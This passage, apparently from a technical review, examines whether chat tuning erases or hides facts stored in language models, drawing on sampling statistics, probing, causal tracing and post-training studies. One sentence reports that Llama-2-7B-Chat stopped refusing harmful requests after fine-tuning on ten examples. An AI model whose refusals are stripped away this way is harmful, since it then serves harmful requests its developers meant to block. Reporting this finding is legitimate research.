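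Counting only the questions on which the two models disagree gives a more precise comparison. Let *b* be the number that only the base model gets right and *c* the number that only the tuned model gets right. The gap in the scores is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, and if the models are equally good, its standard error is

√(*b* + *c*) / *n*.

The eight-point gap could have come from 14 questions that only the base model answered correctly and six that only the tuned model did. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. By the same test, the gap for Gemma 3 27B is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where the tuned model answered correctly all 12 questions that the base model missed, the split would be 42 to 12, and two equally good models would produce one at least that uneven only about once in 19,000 tries.

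The larger test supports this reading. The eight-point gaps for Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo almost vanished on all 475 rows, where the standard error of a gap is roughly 0.02. The Gemma 3 gaps are about four times that standard error. Choosing the best wording on the same 100 questions probably also widened the smaller gaps.

The same formula gives the number of questions a comparison needs. If the two models disagree on 15% of the questions, a tester needs about 2,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of two points at the usual 5% significance threshold. Natural Questions, with 3,610, is just large enough. A test on SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000, would miss such a loss more often than not.

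With 20,000 facts, chance has little effect on the scores. The 10.7-point loss for Llama 2 70B is more than 30 standard errors from zero. The 0.3-point gain for Mixtral is only about one standard error from zero, given that just one of its two versions was right on about 2,500 facts, so the result is best described as a tie.

Testing on more questions would not reduce the other sources of uncertainty. The Llama 3 lead on TriviaQA is far larger than chance would allow on 10,000 questions, but it may still come from which replies the researchers left out. The 13 comparisons in the list test come from only nine base models and three developers. The competition study adds four pairs, three from Google and one from Mistral, but both companies are already among those three developers. Two Gemma models each lost about 20 points, but Google probably tuned them in much the same way, so their losses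 are not independent evidence about tuning.

### Where tuned models come out ahead

Tuned models outscore their base models in some published comparisons, but mostly not because they store more facts. The most common reason is the form of their answers. A prompt containing only the question favours the tuned model, as with FLAN, and exact-match scoring can add to the advantage, as when Vicuna led LLaMA by ten points until the prompt included an example. Random sampling also favours the tuned model, as in the TriviaQA results.

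Other gains reflect real improvement in skills other than recall. Better arithmetic raises scores on word problems, and better combining of facts raises scores on HotpotQA. Post-training doesn't always bring such gains, and GPT-4's average exam score barely changed. Practice questions in the tuning data can also raise scores on a classic question set.

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct factual answers may be an exception. In the experiment described under "Marking the answers", people accepted more of the model's answers after such training. Whether this training adds facts or makes stored ones easier to produce depends on what each stage of post-training does.

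None of these explanations can account for the losses in the Gemma results. The tuned Gemma 3 models fell well behind on areas through both interfaces, and the original Gemma models lost about 20 points on the list test, but Gemma 2 27B lost nothing when only the weights changed. Google's tuning of the first and third generations made those facts harder to produce or removed them, while its tuning of the second generation mostly did not.

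## Whether facts a chat-tuned model fails to produce are lost

The tuned Gemma 3 27B gets many areas wrong that its base model gets right, and there are three possible reasons. The number may be gone from the weights (an encoding failure). The weights may still hold it, but the model no longer produces it when asked (a recall failure). Or the model may recall the number but express it badly, for example by explaining for so long that the output limit cuts off the answer (an expression failure). Developers have to teach the model a fact again only if it is gone. Better prompts or time to reason can bring back a fact that the model fails to recall, and a more suitable marking rule is enough when the model recalls a fact but expresses it badly.

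A drop in accuracy can't separate the three. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts a test item as forgotten if the model answers it correctly before a stage of post-training and incorrectly afterwards. All three kinds of failure meet that definition, and so does a change of luck. Suppose a base model and its tuned version know the same 40% of a set of four-option questions and guess the rest independently. On the guessed questions, the base model is right and the tuned model wrong 0.25 × 0.75 = 19% of the time. About 11% of all items would then count as forgotten although the tuned model lost nothing. (The paper corrects for guessing, using the number of options and each model's accuracy.)

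When a chat-tuned model fails to produce a fact, researchers test it for that fact again. If it succeeds, and not by luck, that proves its weights still hold the fact. Another failure proves much less, because a different test might have succeeded.

### Sampling many answers

Greedy decoding shows only a model's top answer. To find out whether the right answer survives further down, a tester can sample many answers and check whether any of them is right. Pass@k, which LiveBrowseComp used with four attempts, is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability *p*, then

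pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An answer with a 2% chance of appearing in each sample has a 1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples.

Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate pass@k from samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex, gives the standard method. The tester draws *n* samples, counts the *c* right ones and computes

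1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contain no right answer. With one right answer among ten samples, half of all sets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

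The same arithmetic shows that a missing answer proves little about whether the model has lost the fact. The last row of the table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a single sample is right, for cases where none of the samples were.

| Chance of the right answer per sample | 8 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% | 99% |
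| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% | over 99% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Highest chance left open by no hits | 31% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

Khalil and Mourad drew a strong conclusion from few samples. They wrote of Gemma 3 27B that "the tuned model forgot facts it learned", because for many places the right area no longer appeared in any of its samples. The base model gave the right area at least once for 95% of the places, and the tuned model did so for 69%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share fell from 84% to 47%. It fell much less for Gemma 2 27B (82% to 77%) and Mistral Nemo (90% to 87%), the two pairs with a small instruction tax.

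But they drew only 8 to 12 samples per wording. If none of eight samples is right, the model could still give the right answer up to 31% of the time. Even if the count pools five wordings with 12 samples each, the rate could be as high as about 5%. With eight samples, the share of questions answered correctly at least once would fall from 95% to 69% if the chance of a right answer in each sample dropped from 31% to 14% on every question. The model would then be much less reliable, but it would not have forgotten an area it still gives correctly one time in seven.

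Part of the fall may come from the greater confidence that post-training often produces. Suppose the base model gives a wrong area a probability of 50% and the right one 30%, and spreads the rest thinly over many others. Sampling at a quarter of the temperature would make the model more confident by raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to 1. The ranking would stay the same, but the right area's probability would drop to 11%, and its chance of appearing at least once in eight samples would drop from 94% to 62%.

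The model's most common answer also became much less accurate. A change in confidence can't explain this, because it doesn't change which answer is most common, so tuning must have made many correct areas less likely than wrong ones. The probe is good evidence that the model recalls areas less well, but weak evidence that it has lost them.

Drawing more samples would help, but with enough of them a model can be right by luck. A model that picks at random among 100 cities will name the right one at least once in 256 samples 92% of the time. Areas are even easier to guess, because Khalil and Mourad accept any answer within 5%. If a model knew an area only to within a factor of ten and spread its guesses evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each guess would have about a 4% chance of being accepted. At least one of 64 guesses would then be accepted for 94% of places. A tester can estimate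 how often guesses succeed by luck by marking the same samples against the area of a different place of similar size.

Sampling can also miss facts that training brings out later. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on other questions corrected the answers to 6–13% of the failed questions for which none of 128 samples contained the right answer.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

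In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fine-tuned on a narrow subject can pick an answer from a list when they can't produce it unprompted, as people often can. They used a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and two chat-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tuned each one on four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA, with replies that gave the right option and an explanation. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adjustment to add to them.

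The table gives scores before and after the medical tuning. The first three tests are multiple choice. The last two require the model to write the answer and are scored by exact match.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 58.14 → 59.43 | 56.18 → 61.27 | 51.54 → 55.75 |
| MMLU, non-medical subjects | 64.82 → 65.51 | 73.26 → 73.75 | 66.74 → 67.45 |
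| TruthfulQA | 44.17 → 42.65 | 64.75 → 49.03 | 58.74 → 45.89 |
| TriviaQA | 65.03 → 43.95 | 32.96 → 23.27 | 30.57 → 1.04 |
| PopQA | 19.30 → 11.60 | 5.51 → 4.95 | 2.97 → 1.45 |

Llama kept its multiple-choice scores, but its TriviaQA score fell by 21 points. The Qwen models also kept their MMLU scores, but they lost 13 to 16 points on TruthfulQA, so the contrast between recognition and recall is less clear for them.

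MMLU and TriviaQA cover different subjects, and academic facts might survive tuning better than trivia. To test this, Chen and colleagues turned a subset of TriviaQA questions into multiple-choice questions with the same answers. On this subset, exact match fell from 63.1 to 43.8 after tuning, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The model also ranked the first token of the reference answer highest about as often after tuning as before. With greedy decoding, the tuned model should therefore begin its answers correctly about as often as the base model did, so most of the new errors must come later in the answer.

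The researchers read the tuned model's answers to 300 TriviaQA questions that exact match had marked correct for the base model and wrong for the tuned one. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the answer's format or length. In one example, the tuned model began correctly and then added an explanation. The remaining cases were wrong names, refusals, and right answers that exact match should have accepted. A second language model agreed with 97.3% of the labels.

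When the researchers put four solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model got 90% of the 300 questions right. Only 232 of the original failures were format errors, so the examples must also have fixed at least 38 of the other 68. If the 300 questions are typical, a better prompt recovers about nine-tenths of the apparent loss. The facts behind the remaining tenth may still be in the weights, since the base model would probably also miss a few of these questions under a new prompt.

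This result explains a lot about exact-match scores but little about the Gemma 3 areas. In their main comparison, Khalil and Mourad gave every model five solved examples for each area and read off the number. The tuned weights still did worse, so expression failures can't account for most of that loss. Medical tuning on one kind of exam question is also much narrower than chat tuning, and Llama, the one base model in the study, never went through chat tuning.

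Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. While tuning a model on medical questions, they also trained it on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, penalising it for predicting the next token differently from the original model. This raised Llama's TriviaQA score after tuning from 43.95 to 51.62. The model can't have learned the answers from the passages, because the researchers had removed every passage that contained a test question or answer. When they trained on the same passages as ordinary text, the score fell to 32.87, so more general text alone was not enough. The method recovered little more than a third of the loss, and it may have protected stored facts or only the habit of answering briefly.

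Recognizing an answer also takes less stored information than producing it. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, while picking one of 10,000 names takes about 13. A model that had lost most of what it stored about Eurythmics, but still linked the duo with a Scottish singer, could choose Annie Lennox from a list of four and fail to name her without the list. A right choice therefore shows that the model has kept something about the fact, but not necessarily all of it.

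### Checking facts one at a time

Calderon and colleagues addressed this weakness by requiring a model to produce the answer to show that it has stored a fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of its 2,150 facts. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two questions test whether the model encodes the fact. In one, the model is given the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it is given the same text followed by a direct question. Four more questions come without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, with one formal and one conversational wording in each pair. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

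For each question, the model gives eight answers at a temperature of 1, and another model marks them. With *c* right and *i* wrong answers, the question's grade is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*).

A model counts as encoding a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing it if *g* is above 0.5 on all four questions without the article. The researchers allow no reasoning on the encoding questions, because a model could use it to work out a fact it doesn't store. They test knowledge with and without reasoning, which gives five profiles.

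| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models encode 95–98% of the facts and fail mostly at recall. Even with reasoning, they can't recall 11–12% of the facts. Smaller models more often haven't encoded the facts at all. The share of encoding failures falls from 85% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 23% for the 27-billion one, while recall failures without reasoning rise to as much as 40%.

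Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro encodes obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalls them much less often. It encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Some of the errors on obscure facts that earlier studies attributed to too few parameters may therefore be recall failures, at least in the largest models.

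Recall and recognition also differ on reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the article's direction and 74% when asked in reverse. On the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models and easier for nine.

Requiring four right answers widens the recall gap. If a model passed each of the four knowledge questions 90% of the time, independently, it would pass all four for only 66% of facts. Its failure rate would then be 34% on WikiProfile, but 10% on a test with a single question per fact, such as TriviaQA. The encoding figure also depends on the threshold, since a model that completes the passage correctly three times in eight fails the test, although it plainly has some knowledge of the fact. The 2–5% of facts that the strongest models fail to encode is therefore closer to an upper limit on what is missing,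 not counting any facts they guessed from the passage.

WikiProfile can't yet show whether post-training causes recall failures, because the study probably includes no base model. Nine of the 13 models are commercial Gemini and GPT models. The other four are Gemma 3 models, almost certainly the chat-tuned versions, since the researchers gave them instructions and asked them to reason step by step. Base models may have just as much trouble recalling rare or reversed facts, because the text they learned from states each fact in one direction and in few wordings.

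The benchmark would work well on a base/chat pair, though, because its completion question suits a base model, its question after the passage suits a chat-tuned one, and a model needs to pass only one of them. If the tuned model encoded the same facts as its base model but knew fewer, post-training would have harmed recall without erasing any facts. The Gemma 3 pairs are the obvious ones to test first, because Khalil and Mourad found the largest losses there and anyone can download both versions.

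### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also compare what happens inside the base and tuned versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B using causal tracing. This method works on hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. The model sees four solved examples and then labels a statement TRUE or FALSE. The statements come in pairs that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France".

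1. The researchers run the true statement through the model and save every hidden state.
2. They run the false statement and save its hidden states too.
3. They run the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the one saved from the true statement at the same layer and token. If the model now leans towards TRUE, that layer and token carry information that decides the answer.

They repeat the third step for every layer and token, measure the result as the logarithm of P(TRUE) / P(FALSE), and average over all pairs to map where the model handles the fact. In both versions of Llama, the subject, the object and the last token were influential. Across seven sets of statements, the maps of the base and chat-tuned models had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998. The result was the same for a set of facts taken from data used in tuning.

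Du and colleagues then put hidden states from the base model into the tuned model, where they almost always shifted the answer as they would have in the base model. Transfers in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts and has also developed new ones.

None of this shows that the tuned model kept all its facts. The maps are averages over mostly simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and a model that had lost a tenth of its facts could produce nearly the same map. The researchers also set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences. Judging a statement is a form of recognition, since the model never has to produce "France" itself. The experiment does make it less likely that tuning moved facts to other places in the model or made the later layers unable to read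 them. It leaves open whether a tuned model that can't name the area of a lake fails to retrieve the number or no longer has it.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more a model's hidden states reveal than its answers. They used about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess: who someone married, who made a product, which label released a record and who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. They then scored the answers in several ways and, for each way, calculated how often the right answer scored higher across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

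One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidate answers included two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Way of scoring the candidates | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
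| Probability that the model calls the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 |
| A simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 8 of 8 |

The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, so greedy decoding would get this question wrong. Yet its hidden states contained enough information to rank both correct answers above the wrong ones.

Across the three models and four relations, the classifier ranked about 40% more pairs correctly, in relative terms, than the best score based on the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the reference answer to the candidates, and in 9% of all questions the classifier ranked it above every wrong one. That figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

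Luck is unlikely to explain the 9%, which is about one in six of the questions without a right sample. A random ranking would put the reference answer first that often only if there were about five different wrong answers per question, and 1,000 samples on a hard question normally contain many more. But the classifier may use clues other than a memory of the fact, such as whether a company name fits the kind of product. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing relations with many plausible answers, though a product's name can still reveal its maker.

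These cases show that even 1,000 samples can miss a fact that a model partly or fully stores. They don't show whether chat tuning is the cause, because all three models in the study are chat-tuned. The base versions might fail to produce just as many stored facts, and the large difference between Gemma and Llama could come from pre-training or from tuning.

### Forgetting that reverses

Unlike the tests so far, another approach changes the weights, by training the model a little more to see whether old facts come back faster than it could have relearned them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented people so that the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen. They trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and a university. They then taught it to answer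 questions about these people, and finally about 20,000 new ones.

Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the old facts and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the second half should score near zero. The model scored nearly 100% when this fine-tuning was done after 150 steps, and 96% when it was done at the end of the training on new people. Almost all of the drop in accuracy therefore came from facts the model still had but could not produce, and about four points probably came from facts it had lost.

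They found something similar for behaviour instead of facts. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a released chat model, stopped refusing harmful requests altogether after training on ten examples, and then training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%.

According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan gives a possible reason. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to treat a prompt as one of the tasks in its tuning data, and this suppresses abilities that a different prompt can still bring out. If so, a chat-tuned model given the start of an encyclopedia article might respond as an assistant instead of completing the article with the fact.

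Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how training on new facts can hide old ones. They pre-trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The two groups had different sets of possible answers; for example, their hometowns came from different lists of cities. They then trained the model on new people whose answers came only from group B's sets. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw group A again, and then slowly declined.

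Early in the new training, the model learns to favour the answers on B's lists, which helps with every new fact. Because questions about different people have similar wording, this change also moves the hidden states for the old questions, all in the same direction. The model now favours B's answers over group A's, but the differences between the old people's hidden states barely change, so the information is still there. Later, once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shared shift starts to interfere because the network keeps hidden states at a fixed size. Training then reverses part of the shift, and group A's facts return. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline at the end.

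The researchers confirmed this by subtracting the average change in the model's output scores across group A's facts. After this correction, recall stayed almost perfect through the period of the collapse, and only the slow decline remained.

Researchers trained OLMo 2 1B, an open model pre-trained on real text, on documents about either invented people or real products, and tracked its recall of facts it had known before. Recall fell in both cases. It recovered by itself only when the documents were about invented people, whose names gave no clue to the answers. For products, the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift in the weights stays useful and training never undoes it. But when the researchers removed the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix, most of the old facts came back in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size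 had no effect.

This is the strongest evidence that a fine-tuned model can lose access to many facts at once without erasing them. It is less certain how far this applies to chat-tuned models, because both studies trained models on new facts, while chat tuning mostly teaches tasks and a manner of answering. Palit and colleagues also tested only one pre-trained model, with about a billion parameters, and they expect recovery through continued training to be weaker on real data. The shared shift could still occur in chat tuning, where thousands of replies begin in similar ways, and it could make the first token of a bare answer less likely for every question.

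Testers could check this directly on open models. They could subtract the base weights of Gemma 3 27B from the tuned weights to get the total change from post-training, remove the strongest direction of that change from each weight matrix, and ask for the areas again. They could also fine-tune the tuned model on half of the areas that only the base model got right and test it on the other half. Practice improves guesses at areas, so they would need to repeat this training and test with areas that neither model knew as a control. If the tuned model then gave the missing areas correctly but not the control areas, tuning had only hidden the missing ones. If it still got the missing areas wrong, erasure would be more likely, though removing one direction might not undo a long tuning run on many different tasks.

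## How each stage of post-training changes recall

Most chat-tuned models go through several stages of post-training, so it is impossible to tell from the scores of a released base/chat pair which stage raised or lowered recall. Some researchers instead test a model before and after applying a single stage. They find that supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can lower recall of familiar ones, that preference training changes recall little, and that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raises it, in some cases by about 15 points.

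### Supervised fine-tuning

People or other models write the replies used for supervised fine-tuning, and those replies often contain facts that the model did not learn in pre-training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of teaching a model such facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and questions generated from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" Before fine-tuning, they asked each question with ten different few-shot prompts, taking one answer by greedy decoding and 16 by sampling for each prompt, and sorted the questions by the results.

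| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of about 6,000 questions that differed only in the share of unknown facts, and trained the model on each for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training set). The test questions covered different facts of the same 12 types, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training.

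The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples barely changed test accuracy at that point, but training on them for longer lowered it. On a training set made entirely of unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8% after 50 epochs.

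A simple formula captures most of the variation between runs. Let *K* be the number of known examples that the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and *U* the same for unknown examples. Then test accuracy in percent is roughly

36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*.

If half of the training set is unknown and the model learns all of it, accuracy falls by about four points. On seven types of fact that the training data left out, the penalty for unknown examples was 3.0 instead of 8.3. Learning where obscure places are therefore made the model slightly worse at naming a company's founder, for example.

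Gekhman and colleagues (2024) conclude that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. But Palit and colleagues found that learning new facts can shift a model's internal states for all similar questions at once. This hides old facts without teaching any habit, and it explains the results about as well. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether sampling or a little more training would recover the missing answers.

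Chat tuning usually makes only a few passes over a much larger mixture of data. The model may never learn most of the unfamiliar facts in it, and if so, they do little harm. But developers can't easily stop training at the best moment, because that moment differs by task. They can screen the data instead, and Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta kept the tuning examples for Llama 3 in line with what the model had learned in pre-training.

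Developers can also replace the answers to unknown questions in the training data with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, a model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. The first model was therefore right on only 36.3% of all test questions, almost seven points lower than the second. With longer training, the first model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, while the second model's accuracy fell to 38.8%.

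Fine-tuning can also raise recall. Training on "maybe known" facts gave the highest accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for "highly known" facts. Training on facts that the model produces only sometimes apparently helps it produce similar facts more reliably.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, measured how large this benefit is for facts the model has just read. Continuing to pre-train Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 raised its exact-match accuracy on questions about those films from 9.5% to 27.6%. Fine-tuning it on questions about other films then raised accuracy to 30.3%, and the same step added about five points for the 70-billion-parameter model. With the article in the prompt, the smaller model scored 72.2%.

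Changing the order of training helped far more than fine-tuning at the end. When the model was trained on questions about other films before it was trained on the new articles, it scored 48.1%. The way a model stores a fact therefore seems to limit what later tuning can help it recall. Including conversations in mid-training may help partly for this reason, though Jiang and colleagues tested only one kind of document and question at a time.

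Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage a model's general behaviour. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, trained three chat-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers, drawn either from recent biomedical articles or from technical documents on energy. The models' accuracy on questions about these facts rose by about 15 points, but their scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer, covering instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and code. Their MMLU scores changed by less than half a point. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the models did not have to write anything.

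The tuned models had learned to give short answers like those in their training data. On a test of instruction following, their typical reply shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend in lower-case letters, one model replied with a single sentence that began with a capital. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, medical fine-tuning produced a similar split between written answers and multiple choice.

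The remedy was to have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, in its chat template, and to penalise the tuned model whenever its predictions on those saved replies differed from the original's. This cut the average drop in score across all five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts as well as before. Training directly on the model's own replies instead of using this penalty led to a drop of 3.1 points, compared with 7.5 for training on ready-made replies from a public dataset.

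That last variant is the closest to ordinary chat tuning, in which the model imitates text it did not write. It was also the only one with a large loss on MMLU, where one of the three models dropped by 18 points in one domain and 12 in the other. Shi and colleagues did not test the models on Natural Questions or TriviaQA, so the study doesn't show how many old facts they could still produce. The MMLU results do suggest that tuning on replies the model did not write risks a loss that tuning on its own replies mostly avoids.

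### Preference training and the "alignment tax"

Researchers call the loss of abilities that comes with training on human preferences the alignment tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported such losses when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned the model on example replies, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's comparisons of replies, supplies the reward. For the model in the last row of the table, they also mixed pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. All the models have 175 billion parameters and were tested without examples in the prompt.

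| Model | HellaSwag (accuracy) | DROP (token F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 78.1 | 27.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 75.3 | 15.8 |
| After RLHF | 74.3 | 13.1 |
| After RLHF with pre-training text | 80.7 | 15.2 |

HellaSwag asks for the most likely ending to a short description, and DROP asks questions about a passage in the prompt, so neither benchmark tests the recall of facts. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the decline on DROP, so the name "alignment tax" is misleading if it suggests that preference training causes all of it. Part of the decline may come from wordier answers, which lower token F1.

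Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of preference training in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then trained it on preferences and compared its scores before and after this second step. In each round of preference training, the model wrote several replies to a prompt, and they trained it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense scores improved at first and then fell.

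Only two of the six benchmarks in that study are closed-book: ARC, which has multiple-choice science questions, and PIQA, which tests whether a model can pick which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work. RACE, SQuAD and DROP include a passage, though the researchers group RACE with common sense, and the translation benchmark includes the text to translate. None requires the model to produce a fact from memory. Averaging the weights from before and after preference training was the best remedy that Lin and colleagues tried. Research on the alignment tax continues, for example in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), but results on reading and translation are weak evidence about factual recall.

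In the list test by Wu and colleagues, the version of Mixtral with preference training scored about two points below the version with only supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. For each factual question, the better reply was the reference answer and the worse one was the model's most common mistake. Across three models and four question sets, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.3 to +3.0 points.

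These results suggest a small effect in either direction. However, the DPO experiment used preferences about facts, while most preference data concerns style, helpfulness and safety. Gains from that kind of data are likely to be even smaller.

### Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward

Yang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning to answer short factual questions, and found much larger gains. The prompt asked for a single name or phrase with no reasoning. For each training question, the model gave five answers at a temperature of 1, and a model judge gave each a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The method, called GRPO, turns these rewards into a weight for each answer:

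weight = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one of the five answers is right, it gets a weight of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If four are right, each right answer gets only +0.5. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

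The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the model could not learn the tested answers during reinforcement learning. In their table, "Base" refers to released instruction-tuned models before reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already gone through post-training, and doesn't compare chat-tuned models with pre-trained ones.

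| Model | Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 63.54 | 30.15 | 23.52 | 5.43 |
| | Supervised | 62.35 | 29.45 | 29.52 | 5.43 |
| | Reinforcement | 69.89 | 46.39 | 31.44 | 4.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | None added | 54.86 | 22.79 | 21.07 | 3.56 |
| | Supervised | 57.67 | 25.39 | 25.74 | 3.88 |
| | Reinforcement | 65.85 | 36.91 | 27.48 | 4.33 |
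| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 49.39 | 21.42 | 16.96 | 4.15 |
| | Supervised | 51.79 | 23.67 | 22.07 | 3.97 |
| | Reinforcement | 59.94 | 34.12 | 22.27 | 3.88 |

Scores rose by an average of 27% relative to their starting values, or 36% excluding SimpleQA, where the changes are no larger than chance would produce. The hand check described under "Marking the answers" suggests that the true gains are somewhat smaller, because the judge wrongly rejected fewer answers after training than before.

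GRPO failed on SimpleQA because of how it weights answers. A model that gets 5% of the questions right will nearly always get all five sampled answers to a question wrong, and then no answer gets a positive weight. The researchers saw a similar failure on Natural Questions when they replaced the judge with exact match, which rejects many right answers, and accuracy rose by only one to four points.

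Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions hardly helped on Natural Questions, but on PopQA it produced most of the gain that reinforcement learning did. PopQA's questions come from 16 templates, so a model can learn from the training questions what kind of answer fits each template and which answers are common. That improves its guesses on new subjects even if it recalls no more about them, so the PopQA gains are weak evidence of better recall.

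On Natural Questions, guessing is a less likely explanation for the gain. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers from the original model barely improved on greedy decoding, so training did more than raise the probability of the model's top answer. It moved right answers up the ranking, so that one or two samples from the trained model were about as likely to include a right answer as 16 or 32 from the original. With 256 samples, the difference almost disappeared. Most of the facts the trained model could produce were therefore ones the original model could already produce occasionally.

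Training was also more likely to repair a wrong answer if the original model had given the right one more often across 128 samples. It repaired about 52% of wrong answers when 9 to 16 of the samples were right, and about 84% when 65 or more were.

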